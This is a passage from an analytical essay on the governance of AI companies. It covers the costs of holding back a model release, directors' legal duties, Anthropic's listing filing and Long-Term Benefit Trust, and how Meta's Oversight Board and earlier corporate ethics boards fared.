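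Weighing uses everything the overseers know, but it's the rule most vulnerable to drift, because the cost of delay is a legitimate argument in every decision. The chief executive who asked the imagined safety committee for four weeks instead of eight was inviting it to weigh. Nobody can say with much confidence what harm a month of checks prevents, so the side with precise figures, usually the commercial side, tends to win the argument. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance several interests looks most like this rule, except that the law doesn't set a value for *k*.

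With a viability constraint, the overseers can ignore lost profit until the company nears the floor, and they don't need to put a dollar value on harm. The drawback is that falling a dollar below the floor changes the rule from one where no amount of profit justifies a release to one where no amount of danger justifies a hold. Setting the floor too high would make the body useless, but setting it too low would leave the company little time to recover.

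The third rule is less reckless than it sounds, because overseers who care only about safety may still want the company to survive. If it failed, a rival might buy its models and release them, as happened with the second invented company. If *S* includes that risk, applying the rule will often mean lifting the hold. But the company then survives only as long as the overseers think it useful, which gives lenders reason to be wary.

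### Whose forecasts?

Nearly every figure in the example except the $12 billion is a forecast, and forecasts come mostly from management, which has the sales data, talks to the lenders and hears what customers say about rival products. Overseers usually see the finished forecasts in a presentation.

Small changes in those forecasts greatly change how long a hold the reserve test permits. If management expects customers to leave during a hold, raising the monthly loss to $1.5 billion, the year's losses become 2.4 + 1.3*h*, and the $6 billion reserve permits a hold of only about 2.8 months. If management instead expects the new model to cut the loss only to $0.5 billion a month, the test permits no hold at all, because the firm would be down to $6 billion by the end of the year even if it released the model today. This result is odd, because a less profitable model costs less to delay.

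Managers who own shares have an obvious reason to overstate the threat to the company, but honest managers may do it too, because they will be blamed almost entirely for understating it. Everybody will know about the mistake if they understate the threat and the company fails, but if they overstate it and the overseers lift the hold, nobody will learn how much the hold would have harmed the company.

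Managers can also create a real threat to the firm's viability. If the firm in the example spends $3 billion on computing power before the model is ready, it has $9 billion left, and the longest hold the reserve test allows drops from 4.5 months to about three weeks. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an ambitious company signs large contracts anyway, and a viability constraint gives it one less reason to keep money in reserve.

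Overseers can check executives' claims about a hold against what the same executives tell investors, who usually hear a more optimistic account. An outside accountant could certify the cash balance, but not how customers would react. The rule also has to name its measure of financial health, because otherwise a chief executive could pick whichever figure best supported their case. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported the $80.7 billion net loss, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. These can all be correct because they measure different things. The adjusted figure, for example, leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, among other things.

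A forecast that includes only the cost of waiting is incomplete, because releasing a dangerous model can also bankrupt a company. In the example, an immediate release leaves the firm with $9.6 billion at the end of the year, so a successful claim for $10 billion would ruin it. Anthropic's own filing similarly warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A viability constraint that included the risk of such losses would sometimes require a hold.

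There is a little evidence on what a real hold costs. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Claude Mythos to the public because it thought the risk too high. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) noted at the time that this was unusual for a company valued at about $380 billion and reportedly preparing to list. The decision did not frighten investors away; in late May they put in $65 billion at about two and a half times that valuation. The hold may still have cost Anthropic something, because the very fast growth of its other products and the publicity from having a model too powerful to release could have offset any loss.

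### Directors' duties near insolvency

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors' legal duty is much looser than a duty to prevent bankruptcy. But managers who warn that a hold will bankrupt the company may claim that directors are legally required to prevent it.

Courts worry about almost the reverse problem. In *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe* (1991), Chancellor William Allen imagined a company that owes its bondholders $12 million and whose only asset is a $51 million court judgment, which the losing side has appealed. The company has a 25% chance of keeping the full sum, a 70% chance of getting $4 million and a 5% chance of getting nothing, so the appeal is worth $15.55 million on average. The company as a whole should accept an offer to settle for $17.5 million, but its shareholders would do better to refuse. Settling would leave them $5.5 million after the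 bondholders are paid, while the appeal gives them a 25% chance of $39 million, worth $9.75 million on average. The bondholders would bear most of the loss if the court reduces or overturns the judgment.

Releasing a doubtful model to save a failing AI company would be the same kind of gamble, because shareholders would get most of any gain while lenders and the public would bear much of any loss.

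Allen suggested that directors of a company near insolvency could consider the whole enterprise, not only its shareholders. Some lawyers took this to mean that creditors gained rights against the directors as insolvency approached. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that idea in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). Directors of a solvent company, even one close to insolvency, still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors may sue the directors on its behalf, but they can't bring direct claims for breach of fiduciary duty.

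Directors don't have to abandon a hold just because cash is short, and the business judgment rule would normally protect them if they kept it. The law doesn't set a minimum level of viability above insolvency. If a company wants to limit its oversight body by requiring that the company keep a cash reserve or stay near the frontier, it has to write that limit into its own documents.

*In re Trados* (2013) shows why it matters who declares a company unviable. Trados made translation software, and its venture capital investors held preferred shares, which entitled them to be paid before the ordinary shareholders. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. The preferred shareholders received about $52 million, executives received about $8 million in bonuses for completing a sale, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. Most of the directors stood to gain from the sale or had ties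 to people who did, so the Court of Chancery required the directors to prove that the deal was fair. The court found that they had hardly considered the ordinary shareholders, but it ruled for them because it concluded that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

An oversight body should be suspicious when the people who say the company can't afford to wait would profit from not waiting. Neither *Gheewalla* nor *Trados* involved a public benefit corporation, and it's hard to predict how a court would treat a hold that bankrupted one.

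### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's pre-listing filing is the most detailed public account of what an AI company with an oversight body thinks could ruin it. Risks take up 94 of its roughly 300 pages. That length is weak evidence of danger, since investors can sue over a risk a company omits but seldom over one it discloses. Still, the warnings are unusually frank. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

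The filing's clearest example of a costly decision on principle is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. According to Nolan, the filing warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. So far, the harm has been hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue, which the company put at $17 billion for the third quarter, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

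Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. That would be a mistake if Anthropic ever has to make an expensive safety decision, because shareholders who had been clearly warned would have less reason to feel cheated.

Under the looser tests, Anthropic could afford a long hold. Parekh and Mowshowitz both put its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at the end of June, some $10 billion more than Tully's figure. Zinner reports that the listing and the private sale alongside it added about $117 billion after fees, for a total of roughly $250 billion before any other changes since June. In the year after September, $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falls due. If a hold froze revenue at its third-quarter level for that year, Anthropic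 would take in $68 billion. It would have to draw on its savings for the difference and for salaries and other costs, but it would remain far from insolvency and far above any plausible minimum reserve. OpenAI spent $21 billion more than its revenue in 2025, so it could probably afford only a much shorter hold under the same tests.

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $900 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October version, and Tully counted $630 billion. At the third-quarter rate, $900 billion is more than thirteen years of revenue. A few lost months matter little to a company in this position, but slower growth for years afterward could matter a great deal, and the size of that effect is the hardest part of the forecast to check.

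Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, although he also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, a company can fall behind for a quarter and still grow quickly, but one quarter is weak evidence of what would happen over a year.

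Anthropic's public position is nevertheless closest to the frontier test. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems, and that the company will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the industry does.

That fits Anthropic's earlier decision, in February 2026, to remove a commitment to pause from its safety policy and replace it with goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, as the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may simply give another the lead. But if it were used to limit an oversight body, the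 longest permitted hold would depend on the conduct of companies that the body has no power over.

Anthropic has proposed a way to avoid this problem. In a post reported by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a global agreement on how to slow or pause frontier development, with a way to verify that competitors comply. If rivals had to wait as long as Anthropic did, the frontier test would allow a long hold, and the limit would again depend on the company's cash.

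## Can a body outside the board of directors bind a company?

Directors have legal authority over the company, but a body outside the board has only the powers the company gives it. Most of the outside bodies that technology companies have set up could only advise them. The main exception is Meta's Oversight Board, which can order the company to restore or remove a post on Facebook or Instagram.

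### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) sets out five choices that determine how much such a board can reduce risk: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

The body's responsibilities determine how directly it is involved in dangerous decisions. It could advise the directors on research and fundraising, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. It could also oversee releases, which Schuett and colleagues consider one of the most important points to intervene. But extra checks can backfire if other teams become less careful because they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

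The main choice of legal structure is between an internal board of employees and a separate legal entity. Employees can get information more easily, but managers can disband their board, and members who oppose a profitable plan have little protection. A separate entity can sign a contract with the company that requires the company to follow the entity's decisions. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to sign such a contract, because they would lose control.

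The advice on membership overlaps with the protections against dismissal described earlier, but it also covers how many hours members can work. Reviewing a model before release takes far more time than attending a few meetings a year, and few people with the right expertise are free to do it full-time.

Voting rules can decide the outcome when members disagree. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or a demanding majority can bias a board toward inaction. That inaction is cautious if the company needs the body's approval to release a model, because a deadlock then blocks the release. If the company can release the model unless the body objects, a deadlock lets the release go ahead.

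A company can agree by contract to be bound by an outside body's decisions, perhaps with a clause that lets its directors override them by an equally large majority. Even without such a clause, the body can't force the company to comply, because the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract.

The last choice is what resources to give the body, including money, information and access to outside experts. A company can weaken a body without refusing it anything, for example by sending test results late or hiding an important result in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend funding the body indirectly and checking the company's information against other sources.

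The reasoning about these options is careful, but there is little evidence on how much any of them reduces risk. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's.

### Google, Axon and DeepMind

In 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people that could advise it on AI but could not make binding decisions. The council was to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Google had chosen the members, and two of them were so controversial that employees petitioned for their removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up. Google closed it a week after announcing it. The council had no power to choose its own members and no legal existence apart from Google, so it could not replace the controversial members or continue after Google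 closed it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The board had no veto and no guaranteed chance to object before the announcement.

Axon put the drone project on hold as members of its advisory board resigned, so resigning may have achieved more than advising, though members can resign only once. Axon later replaced the board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

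When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the AI laboratory's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but the companies never published its membership. The founders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it. The founders had no legal right to independence, and after the sale they could get one only with Google's consent. They had more leverage before the sale, when they could have refused to sell without that right in writing.

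DeepMind had an internal review committee that, according to Schuett and colleagues, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Internal committees can therefore influence important releases, but that isn't evidence that DeepMind's committee could have stopped a release Google wanted.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta separated itself further from its overseers by creating a trust in 2019. The trust owns a separate company that pays the Oversight Board's members and staff. Under the trust agreement, republished in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta can't take back money it has given, but it has no general duty to give more. Meta contributed $130 million at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board.

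According to the Oversight Board's charter (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the board has selected candidates, and the trustees have formally appointed them. Members serve staggered three-year terms, up to three each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, and members' pay can't depend on how they rule.

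Meta has more influence over the Oversight Board's trustees. It appoints them, and around the end of each term it can direct a trustee to resign and need not give a reason. This gives Meta no direct way to change a ruling, because the trustees may not interfere in cases. But they approve the board's budget, so Meta chooses the people who decide how much the board can spend.

The charter and the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) divide the main decisions like this:

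| Decision | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a disputed post stays up | The board, unless obeying it could break the law |
| Whether to treat identical posts the same way | Meta, which judges whether this is feasible |
| What Meta's content rules say | Meta, which must answer recommendations publicly within 60 days |
| Who the trustees are | Meta, though the trustees can also remove one of their own with the corporate trustee |
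| Whether to give the trust more money | Meta |
| Whether to amend the charter | Nobody alone; Meta, most trustees and most board members must agree |

Meta has seven days to carry out an Oversight Board ruling on a post. The board's charter states that Meta will do so, but the trust agreement commits Meta only to "intend to follow" such rulings, and the trust agreement prevails if the two documents conflict. A court might not find a conflict, but a company that wanted to avoid complying could begin by citing the weaker wording.

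Two cases from September 2026 show how little of a typical Oversight Board decision is binding. The board ordered Meta to remove two deepfake videos, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner. It also issued nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In the councillor's case, the board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). Meta had to remove both videos but could reject all nine recommendations, which would have affected far more people.

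The Oversight Board's work now extends beyond single posts to account bans. In June 2026 it raised concerns about due process in Meta's bans, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). On December 2 it took up a case about a disabled Instagram account that had Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name, according to the board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). But it cannot review WhatsApp, private messages or marketplace listings unless Meta decides otherwise, and its charter gives it no power to order changes to the algorithms that choose what people see.

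### What the board has achieved

Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to two of its members in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

That percentage probably overstates the Board's influence on Meta. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but this includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta described as work it was already doing, as well as those it had carried out. The recommendations that Meta described as existing work may have changed nothing. Writing for Meta, Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but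 responses can include refusals.

Meta has also ignored or bypassed the board on some larger questions. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as how many accounts it had removed. In May 2022, Meta withdrew its request for guidance on content about the war in Ukraine, which the board called "disappointing" (Axios, *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*, 2022).

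In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking program with notes written by users. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to reverse the change. It later warned that such notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026).

### When the money runs out

Irrevocable funding is weakest when it comes up for renewal, and the Oversight Board is now close to that point. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza announced that Meta would pay for the board's operations through 2028. But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signaled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after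 that. Both reports can be true, because a promise to keep the board running doesn't set the size of its budget.

Platformer also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Users can still appeal, so the board won't run out of cases, but it may see fewer that Meta finds difficult. Meta reportedly preferred not to end all funding. One alternative under discussion was for the trust to create a new body that would work for other platforms, which the trust's stated purpose already allows.

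There is no clear sign that the threat has made the board timid. In October, six months after the funding report, the board issued a statement accusing Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member says that depending on Meta hasn't compromised the board's independence, but still wants an industry-wide fund to replace single-company funding. That is an insider's judgment, and outsiders can't see which cases the board might have taken or which criticisms it might have made if its budget were secure.

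### The proposal for AI companies

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos urged frontier AI companies to set up similar bodies, which would rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their minimum conditions are:

- irrevocable funding
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
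- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

They also want the body to control its own membership and to apply standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. The standards could be the company's own published commitments or, as at the Oversight Board, international human rights law. The second condition would matter a great deal for releases, because a body that can only enforce the company's safety policy could do little to constrain a company that can rewrite that policy the week before a launch.

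Yoshino and Lemos admit that their board is "far from perfect" and that AI governance differs from content moderation, but they think many of the board's structural principles would transfer. As members, they have an obvious interest in the reputation of this oversight model. Their conditions are sensible but do more to protect the body's ability to reach a decision than its ability to make the company obey an expensive one.

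### Did the board's power survive because it was cheap?

Taking down one video costs Meta almost nothing, but a release hold could cost an AI company billions. If a hold had cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by an assumed one-tenth, the company would have lost $1.7 billion in sales, about six times the $280 million that Meta had promised the Oversight Board by 2022. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos did no visible damage to its growth, but its own managers made that decision, which is much easier for a company to accept than an order from outsiders.

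The Oversight Board's rules also prevent it from making some of the rulings that would hurt Meta most. A case isn't eligible if the post is illegal in a relevant jurisdiction and a decision to allow it could lead a government to act against Meta. Meta can also decline to apply a ruling to identical posts if it finds this impractical. The board has kept its binding power in an area where complying rarely does much harm to Meta's business.

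Meta probably obeys its Oversight Board's binding rulings in large part because they demand little of the company. It may also obey because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing, or because it likes having someone else settle arguments that will anger people whatever the answer. Comparing the rulings with the board's recommendations can't separate these explanations. The recommendations are harder to follow, and Meta rejects some of them, but it is also free to reject them. A real test would need a binding order that was burdensome to obey, and the board's remit makes one unlikely. Meta's compliance is therefore not evidence that an AI company would obey an order to hold a major release.

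The difference in cost also weakens the contract behind such an order. A company has a financial reason to keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more, in damages and lost trust, than an early release would earn. Even mild embarrassment is enough when the order concerns a single post, but a $100 million penalty is too small to protect an order that delays a release worth $1.7 billion. A much larger penalty might not hold up in court, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the oversight body would lose very little money if the company released a model early.

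Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, though perhaps too late for an election, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The founding member writing in Just Security therefore argues that a body which waits for individual cases after the harm is too slow for AI. An AI oversight body would have to receive each major model before launch, without depending on the company to refer it. Even the Oversight Board's expedited reviews can take 30 days, and delaying a launch that long would be expensive.

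An oversight body at an AI company would also find it harder to get evidence. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can look at a disputed post themselves, but evidence about an unreleased model comes largely from tests the company runs. Meta can refuse the board's requests for additional information if it decides the board doesn't reasonably need the information. An AI company with the same right could withhold the test result that would justify holding back the model.

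An outside body could still have useful binding powers that burden the company less, such as ordering it to publish a test result or to wait two weeks while independent testers repeat an experiment. To enforce longer holds, the body would need a way to penalize the people who run the company if they disobey, such as enough votes to replace the directors.

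## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. They can't order Anthropic to hold back a model, but they can replace most of the directors, who do have that power.

Whether they could do so in time, and whether anyone could stop them, depends on rules Anthropic kept largely private until it prepared to go public in 2026. The listing also introduced a second special share, which gives the founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder decisions.

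### The design of 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee," which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first main funding round in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to have lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the plan.

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This duty is similar to the directors' own, and it would give little support to trustees who wanted to put safety first at any cost.

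The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones. Before choosing someone, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive but don't need their consent. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and have no financial stake in the company.

The trust's power comes from the Class T shares, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round. At first the shares let the trust elect one of five directors. This would rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company chose a gradual start because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought that young companies work best with few people in charge, and that checks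 matter more once a company has large effects on society.

The trustees can also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, which is a broader right than many outside bodies have. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

### Who controls what since the listing

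The trust now holds a single Class T share, which gives it the right to elect four directors. Zinner notes that it has had this right since February 2026 and that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would be sure of only three of the seven seats.

A general shareholder vote elects the other three directors. The seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, have 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four founders can decide how the Class F share is voted, because their company votes it as a majority of its members chooses.

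If the founders can't reach a majority, they must split the Class F votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A votes. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule would matter mainly if someone abstained or left.

The founders didn't have this power before. They held small stakes for technology founders, and Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The two largest outside holders, Amazon with 14.6% of the stock and Google with 13.4%, have only non-voting shares.

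The board's nominating committee can send certain trust decisions to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E shares. The committee also gets advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires such a committee to consist of independent directors. It exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board therefore allowed a founder to sit on the committee that can send the trust's decisions to a vote.

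| Position or decision | Who chooses or decides | Who can remove or block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four directors | The trust | The trust; one seat needs an additional approval |
| Three directors | The general vote, which the founders' share decides | The general vote |
| Trustees | The sitting trustees, by majority | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |
| Certain decisions of the trust | The trustees | Employees, if the nominating committee sends the decision to them |
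| The founders' 50.1% | Any four of the seven founders | Nobody, while at least three founders remain |
| The chief executive | The board | The board |
| The release of a model | Management | The board |

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Class A shareholders themselves would then elect the three directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers. The trust's Class T share has no end date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave.

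### What would happen to a disputed release

Suppose managers at Anthropic plan to release a model in three weeks, but some of its testers think the model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. A trustee hears about the disagreement.

The trustees can ask for the test results and advise the managers, which Anthropic describes as part of the trust's role. But they can't forbid the release. Under the company's listing documents, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also aren't guaranteed a formal warning. The charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain major steps, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Letting customers use a model over the internet may not count as a transfer, though handing it to another company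 clearly would.

The trustees would next call the directors, four of whom could vote to hold back the model and dismiss a chief executive who refused. But no special rule requires managers to bring the question to the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such releases. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

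The four directors whom the trust elects don't have to do what it asks. They have their own fiduciary duties, and they may think the testers are wrong. If they refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. But the trustees would have to find replacements willing to join a public company during a crisis, and the additional approval or an employee vote might delay them further. In the example, the trustees have three weeks. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October.

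An empty seat matters a great deal when the board is evenly split. In October, the trust had three directors on the board and shareholders had elected the other three. loops found that the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted for a hold and the others against it, Dario Amodei would have cast the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

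The trustees' power would be much more useful before a dispute than during one. They can choose directors who will ask about test results without prompting, and replace those who don't. Managers who know this have a reason to delay a questionable release themselves. Anthropic seems to have intended something like this. It wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions, and that the trust could ensure that leaders had incentives to test for catastrophic risks and not to put being first to market above everything else.

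Other descriptions of the trust suggest more direct power. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. Both descriptions are fair if they include what the trust can do through its directors, but the trustees themselves have no veto.

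### The investor override

Anthropic's lawyers also gave shareholders a way to overrule the trust. Morley and his co-authors describe three ways to change its powers:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the right to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders, meaning far more than half, can impose a change without the trustees.

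The time limit on the second route is sensible because, without it, trustees who had chosen most of the directors would be negotiating with their own appointees. If the 2023 terms still applied in February 2026, that route closed that month.

The third route is the investor override, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe". The company justified it by saying that structures like this are rarely right on the first try. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't publish the figures.

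In late 2024, the website AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and published an analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One clause contained two alternative thresholds. The first combined requirements for several groups, including half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the votes of the other preferred shares. The second was 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's shares and non-voting shares. AI Lab Watch couldn't tell whether this clause was the failsafe Anthropic had described or whether the failsafe was in the private trust agreement.

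The trust agreement is more likely to contain such an override, because loops found none in the charter of October 2026. Under that charter, shareholders could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust consented. Anthropic hadn't published its voting agreement with the trust either, and that agreement might limit how the trust chooses directors.

It is unclear whether the old override survived the listing. The route that relied on preferred shareholders almost certainly did not survive in its old form, because preferred shares normally convert to common stock when a company lists, and Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. A threshold based on all general votes could have survived, but the founders' share of those votes would have completely changed its effect.

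To see why, suppose that an override needs a fraction *T* of the general votes and that the Class F share counts. If the founders vote against it, it fails, because all the other shareholders together have only 49.9%. If the founders vote for it, they need the following fraction of the Class A votes:

(*T* − 0.501) ÷ 0.499

| Votes needed for an override | If the founders' share opposes it | If the founders' share supports it | If the founders' share doesn't count |
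| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | It can't pass | 49.9% of Class A | 75% of Class A |
| 85% | It can't pass | 69.9% of Class A | 85% of Class A |

Under an 85% rule that counts the Class F share, public investors who thought the trustees were ruining the company could do nothing without the founders. The founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and by a rough calculation the seven together hold about a seventh of the class.

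If the Class F share doesn't count, the founders could still almost block an override on their own. An override that needs 85% of the votes fails if slightly more than 15% go against it, so with a seventh of Class A, the founders would need only a small share of the votes from other stockholders.

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper by Fried and Reiter, who consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement. They wrote it before the founders received their special share. An override that investors can use only with the founders' permission protects them much less against a failure that the founders and the trustees cause together.

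The listing also created another way to bypass the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with employees' help. An employee vote has some appeal because employees know more about the company than investors do, and many joined for its mission. But many also have a financial stake through their shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they defeated their board in 2023. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on some similar questions, which is more orderly than what happened at OpenAI but limits the trustees at least as much.

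### The record so far

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors to Anthropic's board. It could elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, didn't join the board until 2024. Finding a good director can take months, and choosing a poor one would have been worse than the delay.

The trust also took a long time to gain its board majority. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained, one increase in the trust's power was due a set time after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The site compared this with an estimate that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. This let the existing board decide when one of the waiting periods before it lost control would begin.

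In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. He joined Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell, which gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats about a year before Anthropic's deadline for a majority. Kreps resigned the following month, leaving the trust's appointees as three of the six remaining directors.

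Trustees have turned over faster than directors. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. The other current trustees are Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic listed.

That seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, and it makes sense for a company to hire people whose judgment it knows. But the other trustees would be easier to trust if they had to wait a year or two after leaving the trust before working for Anthropic.

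Trustees also reportedly influenced the decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos. This is the closest thing to evidence that the trust affects releases, but outsiders can't tell whether management would have decided differently without the trustees' advice. Nobody has seen the trust remove a director or try to stop a release that management wanted.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

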